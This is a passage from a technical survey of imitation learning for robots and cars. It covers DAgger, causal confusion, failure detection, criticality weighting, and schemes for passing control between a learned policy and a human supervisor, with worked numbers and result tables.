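2. The policy runs, and the system records the situations that it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action that the policy should have taken.
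4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and a new policy learns from the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In the second step, the expert's action can replace the policy's with a probability that falls each round. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the data with situations that a better policy would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and a simple linear policy learned it from small images. With ordinary behavioral cloning, more laps from the expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off.

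In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because no demonstration began from that position. DAgger recorded such positions and learned to get out of them. Letting the expert act part of the time in early rounds raised the average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030, perhaps because it left fewer near-identical examples of Mario standing still.

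DAgger's guarantee has the form $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected over $N$ rounds. If no available policy can handle those situations, $\epsilon_N$ is large and the guarantee is weak. The proof also assumes a type of loss function that neural networks generally do not have. Foster and colleagues show that, under the conditions in which cloning loses its length penalty, no interactive method can improve on cloning in every case. DAgger can still help greatly in some cases, such as when the expert's usual behaviour is complicated but recovering from a mistake is simple.

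### Labelling without the controls

DAgger depends on people being able to say what they would have done. A driver normally steers, sees the car respond and adjusts, but a person labeling a recorded run has to choose each action without seeing its effect.

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, had ten students teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster of four. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then gave 40 more and, separately, labelled 40 runs of the robot's policy in two rounds. To label a run, they watched a video of it at half speed and indicated the right movement with a mouse. Policies trained on 60 demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for policies trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 labelled runs.

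To check the labels, five of the students tried to reproduce with the mouse the actions they had taken with the controller. The correlation between the mouse and controller actions was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending or retracting the arm. The change of device may explain part of the mismatch. Still, the corrections were added to the training data as if they expressed the same standard as the demonstrations, though they often did not.

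Random labelling errors probably explain only part of the problem. In simulated grid worlds, Laskey and colleagues replaced the expert's label with a random action 30% of the time, and policies trained with both ways of collecting data still reached the expert's performance at a similar rate. The labelled runs also took the real robot into harder situations, where it would have had to back up or change direction sharply. The study does not separate the effects of these situations and the inconsistent labels.

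DAgger can also fail to converge to the best policy even when every label is correct. Laskey and colleagues prove this with a robot that passes three forks and can only learn to always turn left or always turn right. Always turning left is better, but the robot sometimes slips at the first fork and ends up on the right-hand side, where the expert would turn right twice. If the robot slips in more than three quarters of the initial demonstrations, right turns outnumber left turns and the policy learns to turn right. Every later run then goes down the right-hand side and collects one "left" label and two "right" labels, so right turns stay in the majority. Ordinary cloning would find the better policy with enough demonstrations.

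If the robot slips 25% of the time, this happens with a probability of 25% after one initial demonstration but only 0.4% after four. A policy that could turn differently at different forks would avoid the trap. In the grid worlds too, DAgger beat cloning when the policy was linear, but not when it was flexible enough to represent the expert. These results suggest that modern networks need DAgger less than the linear policies of 2010 did, although the continuous-action results are a reason for caution. A person who takes the controls instead of labelling afterwards gets feedback on the correction, which removes one source of inconsistency.

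### What the expert knew and the recording lacks

A recording can also omit information about a situation that the expert used. In an example from *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023), the expert knows the speed limit and the policy does not, which makes imitation impossible. If half the roads have a limit of 30 and half a limit of 50, and the policy observes nothing that distinguishes them, a policy trained with squared error drives at 40 everywhere. Labelling more of its runs would not help, because the policy still could not predict the labels from what it observes.

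However, giving a policy more information can make it perform worse. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found this in several simulated control tasks and in realistic driving. A policy learns to rely on whatever predicts the expert's action, even if it didn't cause the action. The standard example is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The driver brakes for a pedestrian, which turns on the light, and the light then predicts very well that the driver will still be braking a moment later.

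Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps, in which the driver brakes ten times for ten steps each. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first step of each stop and the first step after it, so it makes 20 errors and is 98% accurate. A policy that looks for pedestrians and recognises the need to brake with 95% accuracy has a higher error rate on the recordings. On the road, however, a policy that follows the light never brakes, because the light stays off until something else presses the pedal. If something did press it, the policy would never release it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) gives "the latching problem" as another name for this. The problem may also be why extra velocity readings hurt the robomimic policies so much, though Mandlekar and colleagues did not test that explanation.

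More recordings of the same kind strengthen the misleading association. De Haan and colleagues use targeted interventions to find out which inputs matter, either by letting the policy act in the environment or by querying the expert. In the braking example, a test run in which the policy ignores the light would quickly show whether it needs the light. DAgger can also help, because an expert who sees the car approach a pedestrian with the light off will label that step "brake".

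This works only if the real cause is in the observations. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that practical studies of causal confusion implicitly assume that it is. A policy can learn to use the pedestrian because the pedestrian is in the camera image. But if the driver is following a speed limit remembered from a sign several miles back, someone has to add that limit to the recordings.

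### Detecting a gap while the policy runs

A developer cannot list every missing situation in advance, but a running system can look for signs that it has reached one. One sign is disagreement among copies of the policy trained from different random starting points, which Gandhi and colleagues used to vet new demonstrations. If copy $k$ predicts action $\mu_k(o)$ and the average of the $K$ predictions is $\bar\mu(o)$, their disagreement is

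$$d(o) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \mu_k(o) - \bar\mu(o) \rVert^2.$$

Training pulls the copies together where there are recordings and leaves them free to differ elsewhere.

However, the copies can all be wrong in the same way. If they have all learned to brake only when the light is on, they will agree even as the car approaches a pedestrian. Conflicting demonstrations can also make the detector unreliable. If half the drivers pass a box on the left and half on the right, copies trained with squared error all predict driving into the box, with little disagreement. If each copy instead picks one of the two sides, they disagree strongly even though the situation is familiar.

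Novelty scores measure how far the current observation is from its nearest neighbours in the training data, usually after a network has compressed the images, and don't consider the actions. Such a score detects an unfamiliar object on the table even if the policy's confidence is high. It may also rise for a new tablecloth that doesn't affect the task, and stay low when a nut is stuck at a slight angle, because the image has hardly changed.

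Failure detectors monitor the policy's behaviour instead. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, combines two of them in a system called Sentinel. The first checks whether successive chunks of predicted actions agree where they overlap in time. They disagree if, for example, one chunk moves the robot left and the next moves it right over the same period. The second uses a model that interprets images and text to judge whether the task is progressing. The two complement each other, since a robot that smoothly places the nut beside the peg is consistent but makes no progress. Neither detector needs examples of failure for training.

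Any of these scores needs a threshold. One way to set it is to record 19 successful runs of the policy and use the highest score that occurs in any of them. If a new successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 runs, so it has at most a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm. This method doesn't limit the rate of missed failures, because it uses only successes. The 5% limit also stops being valid if the conditions change, which is when a detector is most useful.

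Even a fairly accurate failure detector can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. For example, a detector might miss 20% of failures and raise false alarms on 5% of successful attempts. If the policy fails in 10% of 1,000 attempts, the detector catches 80 failures, misses 20 and raises 45 false alarms. If a better policy fails in only 1%, the detector catches 8 failures, misses 2 and raises about 50 false alarms, so 86% of its alarms are false. This matters if every alarm calls a person to help.

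### Where small mistakes matter

Not every deviation deserves an alarm, because many correct themselves. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, measure how much a small error in each recorded situation could harm the outcome. They define the criticality of a situation $s$ as

$$C(s) = \max_{\delta}\; \bar{Q}\big(s, \pi_E(s) + \delta\big) - \bar{Q}\big(s, \pi_E(s)\big),$$

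where $\pi_E(s)$ is the expert's action, $\delta$ is a disturbance within a fixed small limit, and a higher $\bar{Q}$ means that failure is more likely. If the worst small disturbance would raise the chance of failure from 5% to 60%, the situation is critical. If it would raise it only to 6%, the situation is forgiving.

The SCRIM method estimates $\bar{Q}$ by keeping a cloned policy fixed and using reinforcement learning to train a second policy that makes it fail by slightly changing its actions. In a task with a hammer, criticality peaked just before the grasp, while the gripper was lining up with the handle. A small error at that moment can make the hammer fall, even though little appears to be happening.

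Ciftci and colleagues then trained new policies that gave critical steps more weight, or used only a quarter of the steps. The table gives success rates over 100 simulated attempts per task:

| Training data | Stacking cubes | Turning a tap | Inserting a peg | Hammering a nail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps, equal weight | 68% | 39% | 26% | 61% | 48.5% |
| All steps, weighted by criticality | 91% | 47% | 25% | 83% | 61.5% |
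| A random quarter | 73% | 41% | 14% | 60% | 47.0% |
| A quarter, chosen by criticality | 83% | 43% | 13% | 77% | 54.0% |

Weighting did not help with the peg, because the ordinary policy was already relatively accurate at critical steps and extra weight on those steps could add little. On a real robot, weighting raised the success rate from 56% to 76% in stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% in hanging a roll of tape on a hook. Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so chance could explain the first gain but is less likely to explain the second.

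Steps that are hard to predict may be critical, which is a reason not to discard them. DemInf gave its lowest scores to steps around the grasp, close to where SCRIM found the highest criticality in the hammer task. The average criticality over a whole recording can also reveal a fragile success, such as a cube that balances on the edge of another. A record of only success or failure would rate that demonstration the same as one with the cube in the middle.

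Ciftci and colleagues note that SCRIM cannot discover recoveries that are absent from the recordings. A developer could still use it to identify where to record them.

### Filling gaps without a live expert

The most direct remedy is to record recoveries on purpose. An operator can jam a nut, start recording and then free it. The recording should start after the jam, because otherwise a cloned policy would learn to jam the nut too. Someone also has to anticipate which mistakes the policy will make. Shifting the camera images avoided some of this work for Pomerleau's ALVINN, but only because the right correction could be calculated from simple geometry, which is rarely possible for a jammed nut.

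Injected noise produces recoveries without anyone having to plan them. While a person demonstrates the task, the system adds small random disturbances to the actions that the machine carries out, but it records the actions that the person chose. In the lane example, the car now moves according to

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.5x_t + \eta_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the disturbance. If its standard deviation is 10 centimetres, the car's position varies with a standard deviation of about 11.5 centimetres. The recordings then contain deviations on both sides together with the driver's corrections. They support the rule $a = -0.5x$ and clearly contradict $a = 0.05x$, which fitted the undisturbed recordings perfectly.

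The person stays in control and sees the effect of every action, so adding noise avoids the difficulty that the students in Laskey and colleagues' study had with labelling. Noise also has theoretical support, since Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids severe growth of errors if the expert steadies the system and the recorded trajectories are spread widely enough. Too little noise leaves the car close to its usual path, while too much can make the demonstration dangerous or impossible. Small disturbances around a good path also seldom produce a qualitatively different situation, such as a nut under the table.

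A third approach adds an explicit objective to imitation, for example by minimising

$$L_{\text{imitation}}(\theta) + \lambda\, P_{\text{collision}}(\theta),$$

where $P_{\text{collision}}$ is the probability of a collision when the policy drives in a simulator and $\lambda$ sets its importance. The policy can then learn something from situations that no driver recorded, because the simulator can detect a collision even where there is no human action to copy. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, combined imitation of human driving with reinforcement learning from simple rewards for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The combination helped most in the difficult scenarios, which ordinary driving data cover poorly.

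Someone still has to write the objective and choose $\lambda$, which is part of the work that demonstrations were supposed to remove. Suppose the more human-like of two ways to pass a cyclist has an imitation loss 0.5 lower but a collision probability of 2% instead of 0.1%. The policy will take the safer one only if $\lambda$ is above about 26. The written objective can be short, however, because imitation still supplies the criteria that are hard to specify, such as how abruptly to brake. The objective can also correct a habit that most drivers share, such as rolling through stop signs, which imitation alone would not remove.

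Learning from an added reward can take a lot of practice. Ciftci and colleagues compared SCRIM with a method that keeps the cloned policy and uses reinforcement learning to train small corrections to its actions. With the same number of practice attempts on the real robot as SCRIM, the corrections raised success at stacking cubes only from 56% to 60%, and lowered it at hanging the tape from 56% to 4%. In simulation, the corrected policy did well at hammering but worse than the original policy on the other three tasks. They argue that far more actions break a task than improve it, so a method that searches for improvements by trial and error needs many more attempts than one that searches for weak points.

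## Passing control between the policy and a human

Even a carefully trained policy will meet situations it cannot handle, and the usual safeguard is a person who can take control while it runs. Taking control this way is called an override or, in many papers, an intervention. At every step, the software has to turn the policy's action $a_\pi$ and the human's action $a_H$ into the single action $a$ that the machine carries out.

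### Takeover, blending and correction

Full takeover uses one command and ignores the other:

$$a = g\,a_H + (1-g)\,a_\pi,$$

where $g$ is 1 while the person has control and 0 otherwise. Blending mixes the two commands with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$a = (1-w)\,a_\pi + w\,a_H.$$

Takeover is therefore a special case of blending, as *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) blends an operator's joypad input with the output of an obstacle-avoidance program, giving each a fixed weight of 0.5 chosen by rule of thumb.

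Blending can fail in the same way as a policy trained on drivers who pass a box on different sides. Suppose the policy steers left around the box (−1), the person steers right (+1), and any value between −0.6 and 0.6 hits it. If the person's command has weight $w$, the blended action is $2w - 1$, so every weight between 0.2 and 0.8 causes a collision, although both commands were safe. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) makes the same point about whole trajectories, and *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that such blends can be very hard to predict.

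People can compensate by exaggerating their commands, but this causes other problems. If $w$ is 0.5, the policy steers at −0.2 and the person wants 0.2, the person has to command 0.6. If the policy then changes to 0.2, the car steers at 0.4, twice as far as intended. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) reports that pilots who notice a control system altering their inputs often overcorrect, and pilot and system then work against each other. The recorded command of 0.6 would also be a misleading demonstration, because the person would not steer that way with full control.

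The third rule adds a correction $c$, scaled by $\eta$, to the policy's action:

$$a = a_\pi + \eta\,c.$$

This suits small errors. If the gripper is slightly too far left, the person can nudge it right and leave the rest to the policy. But a correction is only right for the action it was meant to correct. With $\eta = 1$, a correction of 1.6 turns a left pass at −1 into a right pass at 0.6. If the policy had already chosen a right pass at 1, the same correction would give 2.6, far beyond full lock. Limiting corrections to 0.2 would prevent this, but then they could not turn a left pass into a right one.

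In some recent systems, the person takes over fully and a second network learns a correction to add to the policy's action. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) does this for two tasks with a two-armed robot. Its correcting network receives the policy's proposed action as an input, so the correction can depend on that action.

Full takeover avoids mixing commands, but switching control can cause other problems. If the person's controller and the robot's arm are in different positions, the arm may jump. Frequent switching is also risky because, as Kelly and colleagues point out, two controllers that are each stable alone can be unstable when they alternate. In the version of DAgger where a weighted coin toss at each step decides whether the car executes the driver's action or the policy's, the driver may feel the switching as a lag in the steering.

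### When the person decides

Control is human-gated if the person decides when to take over and when to return control. In HG-DAgger, the policy drives until the expert judges that the car has left the "permitted set", meaning the situations that the expert considers safe. The expert takes over by turning the steering wheel, brings the car back into that set and presses a button to return control. The system records the expert's actions only while the expert has uninterrupted control.

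Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. In about 5,000 recorded steps, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers caution that there was too little driving on the real car for firm conclusions.

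Nobody writes down the permitted set, but the overrides provide some evidence about it. Kelly and colleagues recorded how much several copies of the policy disagreed at each override, and used the average over the last quarter of the overrides as a threshold. They then started simulated drives from similar positions above and below the threshold. The policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre and left the road 20 times as often when it started above the threshold as when it started below. The threshold was therefore related to real danger, but it also depended on the driver. A more nervous driver would probably have taken over earlier, which would have lowered the threshold.

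The arrangement requires the expert's constant attention. Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable where an expert cannot quickly recognise and react to an unsafe situation.

### When the robot asks

In robot-gated control, the system calls the person. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, use two triggers: novelty, measured by disagreement among copies of the policy, and risk, which is 1 minus an estimate of the policy's chance of completing the task. The second trigger covers familiar situations that are still difficult, such as a ring wedged against the side of the cylinder it should slide over. The rules are:

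- Call the person if novelty is above $\delta_h$ or risk is above $\beta_h$.
- Return control if the person's and the policy's actions differ by less than $\delta_r$ and risk is below $\beta_r$.

The risk threshold for returning control to the policy, $\beta_r$, is stricter than the one for handing control to the human, $\beta_h$. If $\beta_h$ is 0.8 and $\beta_r$ is 0.3, lowering the risk to 0.7 does not end the human's intervention. With a single threshold at 0.8, control could pass back and forth while the risk hovered around that value.

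The developer sets these thresholds indirectly by choosing a budget, the share of steps at which the robot may ask for help. With a budget of 1%, $\delta_h$ is the novelty level that 1% of past situations exceeded, and $\beta_h$ is the risk level that 1% exceeded. Each trigger has its own 1%, so the total can reach 2%. In a simulated task with the ring and cylinder, novelty triggered a switch at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

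The table compares methods on this task, with averages per successful training attempt. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are earlier robot-gated methods that predict how far the policy's action differs from the person's:

| Method | Overrides per attempt | Steps under human control | Success of the final policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
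| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger's higher success rate does not show that it chose better moments to hand over control than the person did. Its overrides lasted much longer, which the 1% budget allows because it limits only how often the robot asks for help. As a result, the person controlled about 42% of the steps in these attempts, against 17% with HG-DAgger, and the policy had more human actions to learn from.

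Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person as

$$B = C\,(L + I),$$

where $C$ is the number of overrides, $L$ is the number of steps lost in switching to the person and back, and $I$ is the number of human actions per override. By this measure, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden than HG-DAgger only if each override costs more than about 38 steps in switching. But the formula leaves out the time that people spend watching.

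A study with ten participants shows what watching costs. Each participant supervised three simulated robots at once. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game between requests. With HG-DAgger, they had no game and watched all three robots:

| Method | Overrides | Tasks the robots completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | no game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
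| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Participants using HG-DAgger gave the robots their full attention, yet the robots completed fewer tasks than with ThriftyDAgger. Participants also reported more mental load and frustration with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than with the other two methods. These results favour robot-gated control for fleets, but they are less informative about a person supervising a single robot.

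Robot-gated control has the opposite weakness, because nobody may be watching when the triggers miss a failure. False alarms that arise when several actions are equally good are easier to reduce. Datta and colleagues compare how two copies of the policy spread their probability over all actions, so the copies count as agreeing if both give left and right equal probability. They simulated 100 robots and 10 scripted supervisors, who gripped a cube in four different ways. The robots completed about 27 tasks when this measure decided which robots got help, and none when the system assigned supervisors at random.

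### Returning control in familiar territory

A system also has to judge when the policy can resume control. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) does this by comparing the current situation with the recordings used to train the policy. It stores the camera images from each recorded step together with the next 40 actions. While the robot works, the system finds the most similar stored images and checks both how similar they are and whether the policy's planned actions resemble the actions stored with them.

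While the policy is in control, the system searches only the recordings of the current phase of the task, because an arm above a box can look much the same before and after the box is packed. While the person is in control, it searches all the recordings, because the person may have completed part of the task.

The thresholds come from six demonstrations that were not used to train the policy. The person gets control if similarity falls into the lowest 5% of values in these demonstrations, or if the difference in actions rises into the highest 5%. The policy gets control back once both scores are outside the worst 30%. In either direction, the condition for switching must hold for two checks in a row. While the policy is in control, the operator's control arms move in step with the robot's, so a takeover causes no jump.

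Tang and Zhi compared this automatic switching with manual switching, in which the operator chose when to take control and when to return it, on seven real two-armed tasks such as folding towels and packing boxes. After two rounds of overrides and retraining, the average success rate rose from 30.9% to 80.0% with automatic switching and to 68.6% with manual switching, although manual switching did slightly better on two of the tasks. The operator was in control for an average of 122.9 seconds per task with automatic switching and 179.9 seconds with manual switching. They suggest that a manual override can continue long after the robot has recovered because its end depends on the operator's judgement and on when the operator presses the button.

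They also tested the switching while the robot opened a lid. They moved the box by 5 centimetres in ten runs and left it in place in ten others. AutoIntervene called the operator after every failed grasp, returned control correctly each time and never interrupted a normal run. Their adapted version of LazyDAgger caught 40% of the failures, never returned control and interrupted 80% of the normal runs. The test covers only one task and one kind of disturbance.

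### Seeing an error before it happens

A person who watches only the robot's movements often doesn't notice a mistake until it has begun. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, give the operator a headset that overlays the planned path of the gripper's two tips on the real workspace. The operator holds a trigger to take over and releases it to return control. The preview keeps updating during the override, so the operator can see what the policy would do next before letting go.

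The preview shows 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds of movement, but the policy makes a new plan every half second. A new plan may drop a mistake that appeared near the end of the previous preview, so the operator may override a mistake that would never have happened. The operator gets almost no warning of a mistake that first appears at the start of a new plan. The preview also shows only the gripper's path, not how hard it will press or how the objects will move.

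The full system averaged a 70.3% success rate with a diffusion policy on four real tasks, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger without a preview. With a large pretrained policy on three of the tasks, the rates were 76.9% and 57.8%. But the two methods also trained policies on the overrides differently. When Jiang and colleagues used HG-DAgger's training for both kinds of override, the preview raised the average only from 37% to 40%, and it lowered success in towel folding from 48% to 40%. The preview's benefit therefore depended heavily on the training method. A more general advantage was that policies trained on the earlier overrides made far fewer recovery movements when there was nothing to recover from.

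### Learning when to step in

The help a robot needs also changes as it improves. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a scheduler alongside a policy that learns by reinforcement learning. The scheduler can leave the policy in control or call one of two automatic helpers. One steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and the other follows a programmed sequence of movements based on where the objects seem to be. A person can still override the system for safety.

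The scheduler learns which choice leads to the most reward. Each call to a helper reduces the reward, and so does every long stretch of control, so helping is worthwhile only if it improves the outcome enough. The system regularly makes the policy work alone for a while so that the helpers don't hide the policy's progress. If the policy advances far enough along the path of a demonstration without straying, later trials last longer.

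On five real tasks, the trained policies succeeded in 89.67% of attempts, and people controlled 0.77% of the training steps. The best of three rival methods averaged 83.67%, and people controlled between 14% and 54% of the training steps across the three. However, people and helpers together controlled 56.04% of the new system's training steps. In a task where the robot moved a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

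The programmed helper had taken over much of the human work. Without it, the success rate was zero on both tasks Lin and colleagues checked. Replacing the learned scheduler with fixed random choices lowered success much less, from 88% to 75% and from 85% to 80%. The 0.77% figure also leaves out the attention of whoever stands ready to stop the robot.

### What sets the moment of override

Two people who watch the same robot may take over at different moments. Suppose a car drifts from the middle of its lane at speed $v$, and a supervisor decides to act once the deviation reaches $m$ but needs $r$ seconds to react. The override then begins at a deviation of

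$$x = m + v\,r.$$

At a drift of 0.4 metres a second, a supervisor who tolerates 0.5 metres and reacts in one second takes over at 0.9 metres. So does a supervisor who tolerates 0.8 metres and reacts in a quarter of a second. The recordings would look the same, although the first supervisor has the stricter standard. Their takeover distances would differ at a faster drift. At 0.8 metres a second, the first would take over at 1.3 metres and the second at 1.0.

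Trust can affect both terms. A supervisor who has often seen the car recover may tolerate a larger deviation or look at the road less often. Someone who glances up every four seconds adds an average of two seconds of delay. Fatigue also slows reactions, so a person's overrides can come later at the end of a shift even if their standard has not changed. These effects are plausible, but there is little evidence for them here. Hoque and colleagues measured workload and frustration but did not test whether either changed when supervisors intervened.

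Teegavarapu and colleagues provide more direct data on timing. Eight people with experience of remote operation each supervised a simulated robot on three robomimic tasks while it learned. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. To judge these steps, the researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and estimated the value $V^*(s)$ of each situation, which rises as the robot gets closer to success.

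The quality of the robot's current action hardly distinguished the moments when people took over from other moments. Recent progress distinguished them better, because people tended to take over after the value had stopped rising or had fallen. The resulting model measures progress as the change in value over the last $k$ steps,

$$p = V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}).$$

The person overrides the policy with probability $\alpha$ when $p$ is below $\delta$, the least progress they accept, and with probability $\beta$ otherwise. Both probabilities come from how often people actually took over.

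On recordings held back from fitting, the progress model detected 61% of the override steps, and 17.5% of the steps it flagged were real overrides. The corresponding figures were 45% and 11% for a model based on the current action, and 8% on both measures for random guessing. Overrides seem to occupy about 84 of every 1,000 steps. The progress model would flag about 290 of the 1,000 and find 51 of the 84 override steps. It performs better than the alternatives, but people let most stalls pass, and a single setting for everyone cannot represent differences in patience. The finding may also partly reflect the protocol, in which participants stepped in when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress.

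The progress model was more successful as a stand-in for people in experiments. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six learning methods on two simulated tasks. Simulated overrides from the progress model produced the same ranking of the methods by final success as human supervision did, while those from the two simpler models did not.

Human overrides did not always help. The researchers scored each action by dividing the number of steps to success after it by the number after the best action, so higher scores are worse. The average was 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations and 3.16 for overrides, and 30% of override segments left the robot further from success than before. Part of the difference may arise because overrides begin in awkward positions. The score also measures only speed, so deliberate caution makes it worse, and a person who switches the robot from a left-hand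 grip to a right-hand one may at first move it further from success.

### The override's own standard

A person demonstrating a task shows what they would do, but the same person supervising a robot decides whether its behaviour is bad enough to interrupt. For example, an operator who would never knock a nut against a peg in a demonstration might let the robot do it because the nut is about to slide into place. The absence of an override is therefore weak evidence of approval, and it may only mean that nobody was looking.

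The two standards can also conflict directly. If an operator paused above the peg to line up carefully, the policy may learn to pause there too. A supervisor who takes over when progress stalls would then interrupt the robot during a pause it learned from the operator. When one group records demonstrations and another supervises the robots, neither may know that they disagree.

Automatic switching does not remove the problem, because its thresholds are standards too. AutoIntervene treats resemblance to the recordings as a sign that nothing is wrong. If it supervised a car whose demonstrators all rolled through stop signs, a rolling stop alone would not trigger a call for help. ThriftyDAgger's thresholds depend on how much help is available, and Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower budget at night, when fewer operators are on duty. A robot might then get help with a jammed nut during the day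 but not at night.

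## Learning from human overrides

Suppose a robot works alone for twelve seconds and starts to wedge a nut against a peg. A supervisor then takes over and places the nut in four seconds. At 20 steps a second, the recording contains 240 of the policy's steps and 80 of the human's. The human's steps show how to recover. The policy's last steps before the takeover probably include the mistake, but the supervisor did not intervene during the earlier ones. HG-DAgger, the human-gated method of Kelly and colleagues, trains only on the human's steps, so it would discard three quarters of this recording.

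### Sorting the record

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) presents a method, EIL, that learns both from the supervisor's interventions and from the periods when the supervisor doesn't intervene. EIL assumes that the supervisor considers some actions good enough in each situation, leaves the policy alone while it takes them, and takes over as soon as it does anything else. The supervisor may tolerate actions they would not have chosen.

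EIL learns a score $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. A higher score is worse, and the policy always takes the action with the lowest score. A threshold $B$ separates good enough from bad. Its value is arbitrary, and Spencer and colleagues set it to 0. The method sorts the recorded pairs of situation and action into three sets:

| Set | Source | Constraint on the score | Loss if the score violates it |
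|---|---|---|---|
| Good enough | The policy's steps, except the last few before a takeover | $Q(s,a) \le B$ | $\max(0,\; Q(s,a) - B)$ |
| Bad | The policy's last few steps before a takeover | $Q(s,a) > B$ | $\max(0,\; B - Q(s,a))$ |
| Override | All the human's steps | $Q(s,a) < Q(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$ | $\sum_{a'} \max(0,\; Q(s,a) - Q(s,a'))$ |

The human's first few steps after taking over can also go into the bad set, because they start from a poor position. Those steps then count as the best actions in a situation the policy should avoid.

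The losses for the good-enough and bad sets add up to a bounds loss $\ell_B$, which depends only on when the human took over. The loss for the override set, $\ell_C$, depends on what the human did. Training minimises

$$\ell_B + \lambda\,\ell_C,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance and was 1 in the experiments. Suppose a car drifts towards a wall, and the policy's last action before the takeover was to go straight on, with a score of −0.5. The action belongs to the bad set, so it adds a loss of 0.5, and training raises its score. The human then steers left, which at that point scores 0.2, while going straight scores −0.1 and steering right 0.5. Only going straight has a better score than the human's choice, so the loss is 0.3. Training lowers the score for left and raises the one for straight. (If every action scored exactly $B$, all the losses would be zero and the policy would have no basis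 for choosing, so training also has to avoid that empty solution.)

The update repeats in rounds, as in DAgger, but nobody has to label every step. Spencer and colleagues prove that at least one policy from these rounds has a loss of at most

$$\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$$

in the situations that it brings about itself. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single set of parameters over all $N$ rounds, and $\gamma_N$ shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. The proof needs losses that are convex in the parameters, which holds for a weighted sum of features but not for a neural network. A version of the guarantee also covers the bounds loss alone, so a supervisor who can only press an emergency stop still provides usable data.

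Copying recoveries gives no such guarantee about avoiding overrides. Suppose a car comes to a fork where only the left road leads to a dangerous stretch. Whenever the policy goes left, the human takes over on that stretch and demonstrates the way out. HG-DAgger can learn this recovery perfectly and reach zero loss while still going left at the fork, because the human never demonstrated anything there. The bounds loss penalises going left and favours going right.

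### A small car on a sharp corner

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a real one-tenth-scale car. At each step the policy chose among 64 short paths, which it scored by features such as curvature and distance from the nearest obstacle. Every method started with the same very poor parameters and one complete example run, then trained for up to 24 rounds of 70 steps on a sharp right turn. A human expert took over to prevent collisions and jerky steering, and the 15 steps before each takeover counted as bad.

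The table gives the number of steps each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions, and two measures of the policy after the last round. Jerkiness adds up the changes in steering angle:

| Method | Human steps | All steps | Jerkiness | Average distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger (recoveries only) | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
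| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with fewer human steps than EIL and half as many steps overall, but its policy weaved, with 90% more jerkiness than the human driver, compared with 18% more for EIL. Recoveries are abrupt, so a policy trained on little else tends to drive as if it were always recovering. EIL also learned from the policy's own smooth steps, where the supervisor had not intervened, so it had examples of ordinary driving. Jerkiness alone is a poor measure of a policy, though, because cloning drove the most smoothly and never learned to avoid collisions.

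The human also kept much further from obstacles than any of the policies did, as one would expect if the supervisor tolerated distances they would not have chosen when driving. The results come from one corner and one careful expert, and they show an advantage for EIL in smoothness but not in human effort. In simulation, EIL also needed less data than HG-DAgger.

### Too much help and too little

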